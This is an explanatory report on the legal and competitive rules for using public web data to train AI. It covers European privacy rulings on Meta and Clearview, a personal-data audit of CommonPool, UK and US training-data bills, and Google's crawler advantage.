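Clearview has given up more in the United States. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting measurements of a person's face, and it lets individuals sue. Clearview could not afford to pay the people who sued it, so in March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives them 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. They receive money only if Clearview is sold or goes public, or if their representative opts for a share of its revenue instead. Attorneys general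 from 22 states objected, partly because the settlement did not stop Clearview from collecting faces. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union probably did more to protect people, because it bars Clearview nationwide from giving most private companies access to its face database.

### The Irish regulator and the European board's opinion

Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in supervising it. According to the Cologne court's judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, Meta told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it wanted to train a language model on the posts of adult users in Europe. In June it announced that training would start on the 26th, but it delayed the start after the regulator and others objected.

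In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on AI models. In its opinion, adopted on December 17, the board said a developer can rely on legitimate interests to train a model, provided it passes the usual test. It also said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract that data from it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to judge this model by model.

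The board also considered models whose developers had broken the law during training. A regulator can fine the developer or, in serious cases, order it to delete the dataset or the model. A company that uses someone else's model should make reasonable checks that the developer trained it lawfully. That could be difficult for a start-up that downloads a free model and knows little about its training data. If the model really is anonymous, however, the GDPR does not apply to its later use.

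After the opinion, Meta sent the Irish regulator a revised plan and made further changes on its advice. Users could now object, and Meta would remove some identifying details from the posts. The regulator neither formally approved nor prohibited the plan, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on its users' posts. The court refused on May 23, 2025, and Meta began training on May 27, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the EU Court of Justice.

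The legitimate interests test has three steps: the company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

Meta easily met the first step, showing a legitimate interest. A commercial aim can qualify if it is lawful, specific and real. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that was familiar with regional customs and could answer questions, help plan a holiday and draft text.

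The consumer group argued that Meta did not need to use the posts, because it could use anonymised or artificial data, or only people's conversations with its chatbot. The judges found no reliable alternative that would have worked as well. The group also argued that Meta should have to justify each piece of data separately. The judges thought that such a strict standard would make it impossible to train AI on the basis of legitimate interests, which the board had said was allowed.

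The third step was more evenly balanced. The posts were already public, and people could find them through search engines. The judges also reasoned that a model is not an archive and is unlikely to reproduce exactly a detail that appears only once in a huge dataset. But they accepted that models can memorise personal data, that this data is hard to remove afterwards, and that adults post pictures of children.

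The judges also asked what users could reasonably have expected. They found that anyone who posted after June 26, 2024, the start date Meta had first announced, should have expected their posts to be used for training, but that people who posted earlier had no reason to expect this. They still allowed Meta to use the older posts because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

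Article 9 of the GDPR separately prohibits using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but not what others post about them. The judges decided that the prohibition would apply to such posts only after the person described asked for removal, as it does for search engines. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that the judges were not entirely sure about this.

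The EU Court of Justice had given reason for doubt in 2023, when it held in another case about Meta that the ban on processing sensitive data covers a whole dataset if a company collects it in one piece and it contains even one sensitive item to which no exception applies. The Cologne judges distinguished that case because it concerned personalised advertising. They also argued that a literal reading would make it practically impossible to train generative AI in Europe, which the EU's lawmakers could not have intended. The judges may be right about what lawmakers wanted, but their reading leaves people to protect themselves from a use of their data that they may never hear about.

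The refusal of the urgent order is final, although the consumer group can still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

### The same test for Clearview and for a start-up

Clearview might pass the first two steps, because it has a commercial interest in selling a face search engine and cannot run one without photos of faces. It fails the third badly. The French regulator said that people who post photographs do not expect a company to use them for police facial recognition, and a wrong match may lead to an arrest. Clearview also turns each photo into biometric data for identifying someone, which Article 9 treats as sensitive. An image model that trains on the same photo doesn't necessarily do that.

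If a Berlin start-up scraped the Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta used and trained a similar assistant on them, its interest would be as legitimate as Meta's. It might have a stronger argument on necessity, because it has no users of its own to supply regional German text, but it would have to explain why licensed or free collections were not enough.

The start-up would have difficulty with the third step. Its model would be about as likely as Meta's to memorise a post, but the people who wrote the posts have no relationship with the start-up and may never have heard of it. The Cologne judges were not deciding a scraper's case, but they remarked that scraping would intrude considerably more on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not apply. They also refused to let AI companies' habit of scraping determine what people should expect.

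By banning scrapers, Meta weakens a rival start-up's case under privacy law as well as contract law. The judges pointed out that social networks, including Meta's, often try to prevent scraping, which gives users a reason not to expect their posts to be scraped for AI training. The start-up would be safer scraping open blogs, because the judges thought that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people might have had to expect public web pages in general to be scraped.

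| Safeguard | Meta, with its users' posts | A start-up scraping the same posts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Emails and messages in the app before training | A notice on its own website, which few authors will see |
| Objection | An online form that Meta can match to an account | An opt-out list, if authors find it and can identify their posts |
| Making posts private | Keeps them out of the training data | Works only if the author does it before the scraper visits |
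| Deletion | Meta can drop the post from later training | The start-up has to revisit the page to learn that the post has gone |
| Removing identifying details | Possible | Possible |

The start-up's scraping would not automatically be illegal. Under the GDPR, a company need not contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort, as long as it publishes the information instead. The board's opinion suggests other safeguards for scrapers, such as avoiding sites that hold especially sensitive information, obeying robots.txt, and letting people join an opt-out list before collection starts. But Facebook's robots.txt disallows most crawlers, so a start-up that followed this advice would not copy the posts.

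Clearview shows how poorly an opt-out can work when people have no account with the company. Clearview needs a photo of someone's face to find their pictures, so people have to give it another picture to exercise their rights. The French regulator also found that Clearview limited people to two requests a year for their data and sometimes replied only after several letters.

Meta's safeguards also have a large gap. The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's objection form protects a person named in someone else's post only if the account holder uses it. Schools, clubs and businesses could not object on behalf of their accounts at all. If the customer had complained about her plumber in a public Facebook post, the plumber would have to rely on her to object, and so would not be much better off with Meta than with the start-up.

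A licence could give an outside developer some of the platform's advantages. Reddit already tells its licensees when users delete posts, and a platform could pass on users' objections in the same way. A developer worried about the third step would then have a privacy reason to buy a licence, and the platform could charge more for it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A new Article 88c would have stated that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems. Developers already rely on this legal basis, but an explicit rule would make it harder for a court to reject it.

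The member states initially opposed the new article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft moved the idea to a recital, which explains a law but is not binding. Industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this would not give businesses enough certainty and that countries might interpret the recital in different ways.

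The member states changed their minds in their negotiating position of October 21, which puts the rule back into an article, now numbered 88bis, and does not require consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). People would have a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). noyb called the vote "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026).

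None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and in early October its political groups were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

The member states' version would help both platforms and scrapers with the first step of the test. It relies on the existing legal ground, so developers would presumably still have to pass the other two steps, and the start-up would still struggle to show that people could object in practice. The member states also want the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies. Another provision under negotiation would permit some incidental use of sensitive data in AI development, which could settle the question about Article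 9 that the Cologne judges left open.

### Public data under US state laws

Bills in the US Congress would restrict the use of personal data for AI training, but for now the only general privacy laws in the US are state laws, which usually exempt "publicly available" information. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) compares the exemptions in California and Oregon with the GDPR, which has no such exemption.

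California's exemption originally covered only government records. Since 2023 it has also covered information that a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, or that comes from widely distributed media. A public Instagram post would probably qualify, but a post shared only with friends or a leaked database would not. Biometric data collected without the person's knowledge does not qualify either, so Clearview could not rely on the exemption for its face measurements. Oregon has a similar exemption but requires consent for sensitive data, including any personal data of a known child.

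These exemptions treat scrapers and platforms more equally than the GDPR does, because a post that is exempt when Meta uses it is generally also exempt when a start-up scrapes it. But they give the person who wrote the post little protection against either company.

The state laws also exempt some small collectors. California's applies only to businesses that pass certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, and doesn't cover nonprofits. Oregon's has no revenue threshold and covers many nonprofits. It generally applies only to organizations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, but a large web dataset could easily include that many.

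### What auditors found in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a free collection of 12.8 billion links to images, with captions, that academic researchers released in 2023. They took the links from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022, much as LAION had done. They warned that the collection probably contained sensitive data and intended it for research, but its licence allows commercial use. The collection and its smaller versions have been downloaded more than two million times.

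Hong and colleagues wanted to know how much personal data remained after the makers had cleaned the collection. In April 2025 they used the standard settings to download a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the total. Software read any text inside the images and flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. The software made many mistakes, so the researchers checked flagged examples by hand before counting them.

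The researchers found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One photo showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and illness in the caption. They also found 142 entries that gave someone's full name along with their race, religion or sexual orientation. Many of these came from news sites, where people may have agreed to appear in an article but not to have their information used for AI training.

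To count CVs and cover letters, the researchers searched for words such as "resume" and managed to download 3,634 matching images. After they removed templates, documents for fake people and illegible images, 805 remained. They could match 168 of these to a real person with an online profile, usually on LinkedIn. The sample was a thousandth of the collection, which suggests that the whole collection contains about 168,000 such documents. The researchers give a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the CVs disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

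The makers tried to protect people by blurring faces. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original software had found none, and a manual check confirmed that 854 of those images showed real people. At that rate, the full collection contains over 100 million images of people whose faces the blurring missed. Most of those faces are very small, so many would be hard to recognise. Anyone who downloads the collection can also turn the blurring off.

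The audit probably undercounts personal data, because the text searches were mainly in English and the researchers counted a CV only if they could find its owner online. It is good evidence that automatic cleaning meant to remove personal data still leaves a great deal of it behind, but it does not show that a model trained on CommonPool would reveal that data.

It also shows how hard it can be for people to delete their data. Copies of 20 of the 168 CVs appeared on several image-hosting sites, so deleting the original would not have removed them. About a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked, but the collection still included their captions, and people who had downloaded it earlier may still have the pictures. When someone found their medical records in LAION's similar dataset, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset's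 makers "are not hosting any of these images".

### Whether strict rules protect people or platforms

On one view, European privacy law gives Meta an advantage it has not earned. Meta's users wrote the posts, but Meta is allowed to train on them, and a start-up that copies the same public text risks a fine. X made a privacy argument against Bright Data while selling its own users' posts, which is one reason to be suspicious when a platform says it is protecting its users.

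Scraping can still cause harm that publication alone does not. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, whose work Hong and colleagues draw on, argue that people have some privacy even in public because scattered information is hard to find. Clearview removed that protection when it made billions of separate photos searchable by face. It harmed people in the street and on social networks, and would have harmed them just as much if no platform had ever sold data.

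Platforms also have a legal duty to protect their users from scrapers. In November 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million after scrapers had used Facebook's contact-finding tools to collect data on about 533 million people. The data included phone numbers, so the case went beyond ordinary public posts. Still, Meta cannot let every start-up scrape its users' data freely, even if it wants to.

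The reply is convincing about Clearview, and about private details such as phone numbers and medical records. It is less convincing about an ordinary public post that Meta and a start-up would use for the same purpose. The main difference there is that the author can object to Meta. If Meta marked the posts whose authors had objected, honest outside developers could leave them out, which would preserve much of that protection, though a company like Clearview could ignore the marks.

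Requiring consent would protect people better than a right to object, because those who missed Meta's email would be left out of the training data by default. Meta would also lose many posts. But the requirement would not help the start-up compete, since Meta can ask all its users with one message in the app, while a scraper has no practical way to ask them.

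## British and American bills on training data

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let anyone train AI on copyrighted works they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out. It has since dropped that plan without choosing another. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed requiring developers to get people's consent or to reveal what they copied, but neither proposal is law. A California law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it in court.

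### The four British options

UK copyright law has no equivalent of fair use. Since 2014 it has let people copy works for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on other people's web pages therefore normally needs licences.

The UK government asked the public about four options and said it preferred option 3, which resembled the EU's general mining exception. It received 11,520 responses. The percentages below come from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the numbers in brackets were calculated on the assumption that those percentages cover every response.

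| Option | Rule for AI training | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 10% (about 1,150) |
| 1 | Require a licence in all cases, and make developers disclose their training data | 81% (about 9,300) |
| 2 | Allow mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | The lowest of the four |
| 3 | Allow mining unless the owner opts out, and make developers disclose their training data | 3% (about 350) |

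These figures are a poor guide to public opinion because most responses reflected the views of rightholders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters. But developers also disliked option 3, for the opposite reason.

Rightholders thought opting out would not work. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* called option 3 "ineffective, unworkable and damaging", and the Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out large numbers of works would be "impossible" for individuals. Several developers thought opting out would be so easy that the exception would cover too little. OpenAI also feared having to check for new opt-outs before every training run. The two sides disagreed about how many works would remain available, and the government concluded that it could not predict the number.

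OpenAI and Anthropic preferred option 2, while Google supported a modified option 3 with a separate exception for research. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, also wanted option 2, arguing that the alternatives would entrench the advantages of the "tech giants".

Groups that campaign for open access to knowledge had different concerns. Knowledge Rights 21 objected that broad opt-outs would make people "relicense access to content they already have lawful access to". The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wanted the research exception to cover partnerships between public bodies and companies. Wikimedia said developers could use its material for machine learning, but that giving credit was a core principle of its licences. Giving credit may be difficult when a chatbot blends thousands of sources into one answer.

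### The amendments in the House of Lords

During the consultation, Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mainly covered matters such as digital identity and data sharing. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed adding rules on AI and copyright. In January 2025 the Lords backed her proposal by 145 votes to 126.

Her amendments would have made developers with links to the UK comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models. Developers would also have had to identify their crawlers and disclose what they had copied. Each crawler would have had to serve a single purpose, so that a site could refuse AI training and still appear in search results.

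The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed these amendments. Kidron then proposed a narrower one that required only disclosure, and in May the Lords passed it by 272 votes to 125. The Commons rejected it on the ground that it would cost public money. The two houses sent the bill back and forth until the Lords gave way in June.

The Act passed on June 19, 2025. It gave the government nine months to publish a report on copyright and AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*) and also required an economic impact assessment. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes the report as part of a compromise over transparency. The Act did not change what developers may copy or what they must disclose.

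### What the impact assessment measured

The government published both documents on March 18, 2026, and said option 3 was no longer its preferred choice. The impact assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not estimate what any option would cost or recommend one. It does give figures for the industries involved:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Creative industries' contribution to the economy, 2024 | £146 billion |
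| AI sector's contribution, 2024 | About £12 billion |
| Possible gain from using AI across the economy, 2030 | £55 billion to £140 billion |
| Businesses that said copyright risks were delaying or preventing their use of AI | About 1% |

Comparing the first two figures can mislead, because the creative total includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that contains much of the AI sector. Without that category, the creative industries contributed about £84 billion. The third figure covers all the benefits of AI, most of which do not depend on training models in Britain.

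The assessment also puts the worldwide market for training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of AI investment in 2024. Licensing everything could cost more, because developers currently take most of their web text without paying. Microsoft reportedly paid authors $2,500 for each book it licensed from the publisher HarperCollins. At that price, 100,000 books would cost $250 million.

### Who pays under each British option

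The current law affects small British developers more than large foreign ones. The government knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. Large developers train their models elsewhere, usually in the United States, and sell access in Britain.

A November 2025 High Court ruling makes this easier. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion but dropped several of its main claims at trial, according to DLA Piper (2026). The court held that importing a model trained abroad can infringe British copyright only if the model contains copies of protected works, and found that Stable Diffusion contains no such copies. The ruling was under appeal when the government published its report.

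A British start-up can rent computers abroad too, but it has to pay for advice on another country's law. It is also more likely to adapt an existing model in Britain using specialist data, and each copy of that data it makes there needs a licence or an exception.

Option 1 would apply British rules to imported models as well. A large developer could pay for licences or keep its model out of Britain. A start-up might have to license its own training data and might also lose access to the foreign model it builds on. According to the assessment, large rightholders are likely to gain more than individual authors, who have less bargaining power. British-owned rightholders reportedly made about 14 major licensing deals in 2024, all with four AI companies, and it is often unclear what freelancers received.

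Under option 3, authors would have to find out how to opt out, do it for each work or website, and check that developers complied. That would be hard for many, since 93% of British creative businesses have fewer than ten staff. If most authors managed to opt out, large developers could make up the shortfall with licences or their own data, while start-ups might be left with too little text.

Universities could keep using the existing research exception under any of the options, but it does not cover commercial work. The publisher RELX wanted the government to say that anyone who commercialises a model trained under the exception must first license the works used to train it. That would protect authors from companies that use universities to avoid paying. It would also make it expensive for a university to start a company based on a research model, because the licences would have to be paid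 for before the company had earned anything.

One of the two alternatives the report discusses is an exception limited to science, research or uses in the public interest. It could help a start-up that analyses medical papers, but one building a general chatbot would still need licences.

The other option is a broad exception with a compulsory payment to rightholders. India's government is considering a version in which developers pay royalties once they sell an AI system. This seems better for start-ups than buying licences in advance, since a company with no product would owe nothing. Authors would be paid but could not refuse the use of their work. It would be hard to set a rate that both sides accept and to divide the money among millions of people, many of whom wrote only a few forum posts.

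### The British position in late 2026

Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government responded in August 2026 that it was still considering such a duty and would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable. It was also reviewing how creators can control the use of their work online.

A government reorganisation has since made it less clear who is in charge of AI and copyright. On October 13, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and digital policy, wrote to ask which minister was responsible and when the review of creators' control would appear.

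Delay in changing the law suits developers that train abroad, because they can carry on as before. British start-ups and authors remain under rules that the government said in 2024 did not meet its aims.

### Hawley and Blumenthal: consent before training

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) in July 2025. It would let people sue anyone who uses their data without their "express, prior consent". It would cover any information linked to a particular person and anything an individual has created that copyright protects, whether registered or not. A successful claimant would receive their actual losses, three times the profits from their data, or $1,000, whichever is largest. The court could add punitive damages and legal fees.

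If a developer trained a model on the forum post about the boiler, both the woman who wrote it and the plumber she named could sue. Claims from a forum with 50,000 contributors could total at least $50 million. The bill would also void the clauses companies often use to keep such claims out of court or prevent group lawsuits.

National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) argues that the bill would make the fair use defence "meaningless". Claims under the bill would not be for copyright infringement, so the defence would not apply. In the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal said the bill would help "put consumers back in control of their data".

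Platforms would lose some of their advantages. If a platform made access to its service conditional on users consenting to more than the service reasonably needed, that consent would not count. To pass posts to another company, a platform would have to name that company in a notice separate from its terms of service. Reddit, for example, could not rely on its User Agreement to license posts to Google and OpenAI, and would have to ask its users for consent, naming both companies.

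As with a consent requirement under the GDPR, Reddit would find it far easier to ask users for consent than a start-up that scraped the same posts would. The bill has no exemption for small companies or research. It covers training a generative model that the developer only uses, as well as one it sells, so a university could also be liable.

The bill may also apply well beyond AI, because it forbids collecting or using covered data without consent and lists AI training as one example. Its literal wording could cover a search engine or Common Crawl's archive. Congress could limit the text to training and exempt research. That would remove much of the risk to universities, but a start-up would still have trouble finding the people whose consent it needs.

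The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and WTFVote records no action on it since. The bill will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The TRAIN Act: a right to find out

The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act would help copyright owners discover whether a developer had used their work, but it would not require developers to get consent. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had done so could ask a federal court to issue a subpoena, an order to hand over records, without first filing a lawsuit. The Office of Senator Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) says the aim is to help owners "vindicate their rights". If the developer did not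 comply with the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

This would cost an author less than suing first and demanding documents later. The cost to developers would depend on their records. A university that publishes its training data could answer by searching it. A large company could assign staff to build a search system and handle thousands of requests. A start-up that had deleted its raw data, or had adapted someone else's model, might not know the answer, and the presumption could then count against it even if it had never copied the work.

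An author who learned that her work was used for training would still have to win a copyright case, and the developer could claim fair use. In *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, the law firm AGG warns that transparency without accountability could become "a status update on the erosion of their rights". But the information could help an author whose work is registered to join a class action or ask for a licence.

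Senators reintroduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025, and Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version in January 2026. IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026) notes that both versions have bipartisan support. Neither has become law.

### California's law on dataset summaries

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, when the developer collected it, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

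California's law does not require developers to list individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on her drawings. She may learn a dataset's name and collection dates from xAI's summary, but she would have to search the dataset herself, if it is public. The law would be more useful to her alongside the TRAIN Act, because the summary could give her a good reason to ask for a subpoena.

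Writing a summary costs any developer fairly little, but the bigger concern is how other people may use it. A publisher could use a start-up's summary as evidence in a lawsuit that the start-up could not afford to fight. A large developer has more money for lawyers but may also have more valuable secrets about its data. The law has no general exemption for small developers or universities that offer their models to the public.

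xAI sued California in late 2025. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, it relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. Broadly, xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

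xAI's concern about trade secrets is reasonable, because choosing and combining data well takes skill and money. But a summary that says only "publicly available web pages" reveals very little to a competitor. It also tells an author very little, so the law is most likely to threaten a real trade secret when it is most useful to her.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting AB 2013. It argues that transparency laws can disrupt "information monopolies", according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute means companies that keep the workings of their AI systems secret, whereas the Ninth Circuit used the phrase in *hiQ* for companies that control public data. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force.

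### What the White House has said

President Donald Trump has sided with developers. Speaking about his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said a country could not have a successful AI programme if developers had to pay for every article or book their models learned from. The plan itself made no proposal on copyright.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. It said it believed training on copyrighted works was lawful, but that the courts should decide. It also suggested letting rightholders negotiate licences as a group without breaking antitrust law. A start-up might find it easier to deal with one group than with thousands of publishers, but a group that represented most of them could charge more. The White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, which might include AB 2013.

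These statements do not bind courts, but judges may give some weight to the government's view. OpenAI has quoted a US government brief in its defence against The New York Times.

### Japan and Singapore: commercial training without an opt-out

Japan and Singapore have already adopted the kind of rule that the Startup Coalition wanted in Britain. Both let companies copy works for commercial data analysis even if the authors state that they object.

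Japan's exception, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, took effect in 2019. It lets people use a work in any way they need to if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Extracting statistics about a novel's language, unlike reading it for pleasure, does not count as enjoyment. The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests.

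The Japanese Agency for Cultural Affairs gave its interpretation in 2024, in guidance that does not bind courts. Under this guidance, a developer that trains a model to reproduce a particular artist's drawings has a purpose of enjoyment, so it needs permission. If a site sells its archive as a dataset for analysis, copying the archive without paying may unreasonably harm the owner. A site's use of robots.txt to block AI crawlers can be evidence that its owner plans to sell such a dataset. An owner who sells data therefore has some protection that an ordinary blogger lacks.

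Singapore's exception, in section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, covers "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access to the works, so it may not get around a paywall. It may not use its copies for any other purpose, and it may share them only to let others check its results or to do joint research. A contract cannot take the exception away, so a clause in a forum's terms that banned mining its posts would have no effect on a company using the exception in Singapore.

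The limit on sharing matters to newcomers. A start-up in Singapore may crawl the web for itself, but a nonprofit there could not rely on the exception to publish an archive like Common Crawl's. Japan's exception allows such a nonprofit more, because it covers any necessary form of use, which probably includes passing a dataset to another developer for analysis.

In these countries, start-ups, universities and large platforms all have the same right to copy, and none has to pay for it. Authors lose the most from this rule. The woman with the boiler could not keep her post out of a training set by adding a sentence to her website, although she could put the page behind a login. The British government expects that a broad exception would lead more sites to restrict access in this way. Start-ups would then have fewer public pages to train on, even with the right to copy them.

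## Google's crawler and the competition authorities

A right to copy public pages is of little use to a developer whose crawler cannot reach them. Google seldom has that problem, because sites must let in its main crawler, Googlebot, to appear properly in its search results. Google also uses the pages Googlebot collects in its AI products. Authorities in the United States, Britain and the EU are trying two kinds of remedy, one that helps sites refuse Google and one that makes Google share data with its rivals.

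### Why sites let Googlebot in

The home-repair forum can block an unfamiliar start-up's crawler without losing any readers, but if it blocks Googlebot, people searching Google for help with a broken boiler will stop finding its threads. Google has about 90% of the British search market, according to *Google's AI advantage*, an article by Palmieri and Hufnagel for Cloudflare. The article quotes the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their pages for search.

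OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate crawlers for different purposes, so a site can refuse one and admit another. Googlebot collects pages for both the search index and AI, which makes sites less willing to block it. Cloudflare sells a tool that blocks AI crawlers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many of its customers blocked other AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot.

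Google does pay for some data, including Reddit's posts, but few sites have as much to sell as Reddit.

### What publishers can refuse

Google uses web pages for AI in two main ways. It trains models on them, and it "grounds" answers in them by looking up relevant pages and basing its replies on what they contain. Publishers may view the two uses differently, because a grounded answer can link to their site and a trained model usually does not.

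Since 2023, a site has been able to list Google-Extended in its robots.txt file. Google explains in its documentation that its existing crawlers still fetch the page and that the entry controls only how Google uses it afterwards. There is no separate Google-Extended crawler. The entry covers training for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, a service for businesses. It does not cover AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, or AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot.

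For years, a site that wanted to stay out of those summaries had to use a tag called "nosnippet", which also removed the ordinary excerpt under its link, according to ConfigDeck's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*. In June 2026 Google added a separate setting to Search Console, its free service for website owners. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) reports that the setting took effect on June 17, at first only for British sites, and that exclusion usually takes one or two days. Google began offering it worldwide at the end of August, according to Schwartz's *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (2026).

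| Control | What the site can refuse | What it cannot refuse this way |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Crawling by Googlebot for any purpose | Nothing Googlebot does, but the site largely disappears from search |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| "nosnippet" tag | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | It also removes the ordinary excerpt from search results |
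| Search Console setting | Appearing in or grounding AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Google's Discover feed | Use in the Gemini app |

A publisher that wants to appear in ordinary search results but nowhere in Google's AI has to use both Google-Extended and the new setting. Google includes every site in its AI search features by default, and even a publisher that finds both controls has to trust Google to obey them. A publisher that blocks GPTBot can check its server logs to see whether the block worked, but if it uses Google-Extended, Googlebot keeps visiting and the logs look the same whether or not Google trains on the pages.

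Sites that opt out also lose readers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode over one billion, and that sites that opt out will get no visits from either. Google promises not to lower their position in ordinary results. But Southern (2026) points out in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that Google has started showing Top Stories, its box of news headlines, inside AI Overviews. A newspaper that opts out might lose its place in Top Stories too.

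### How many more pages Googlebot reaches

Cloudflare handles traffic for millions of sites, so it can see which crawlers visit the same pages. In evidence to the CMA, Cloudflare (2026) compared how many different pages each crawler reached between December 1, 2025 and January 31, 2026.

| Crawler | Operator | Pages Googlebot reached for each page this crawler reached |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 1.70 |
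| GPTBot | OpenAI | 1.76 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 2.99 |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 3.26 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 5.09 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 167 |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 714 |

Googlebot reached only about 8% of the pages in the sample. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures because it wants regulators to make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers for search and AI, which would give sites a reason to buy Cloudflare's tools to block or charge the AI crawler. Its sample also covers only sites on its own network, which may block AI crawlers more often than other sites because they already have those tools.

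Google's lead over the largest AI developers is also unstable. In October and November 2025, Googlebot reached 11.6% of the sampled pages, about 3.2 times the 3.6% reached by OpenAI's GPTBot, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic's ClaudeBot reached 2.4%. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was still using the 3.2 ratio on January 30, 2026, PPC Land reports, although the newer figure was 1.76. If the two samples are comparable, ClaudeBot's share of pages roughly doubled within a few months.

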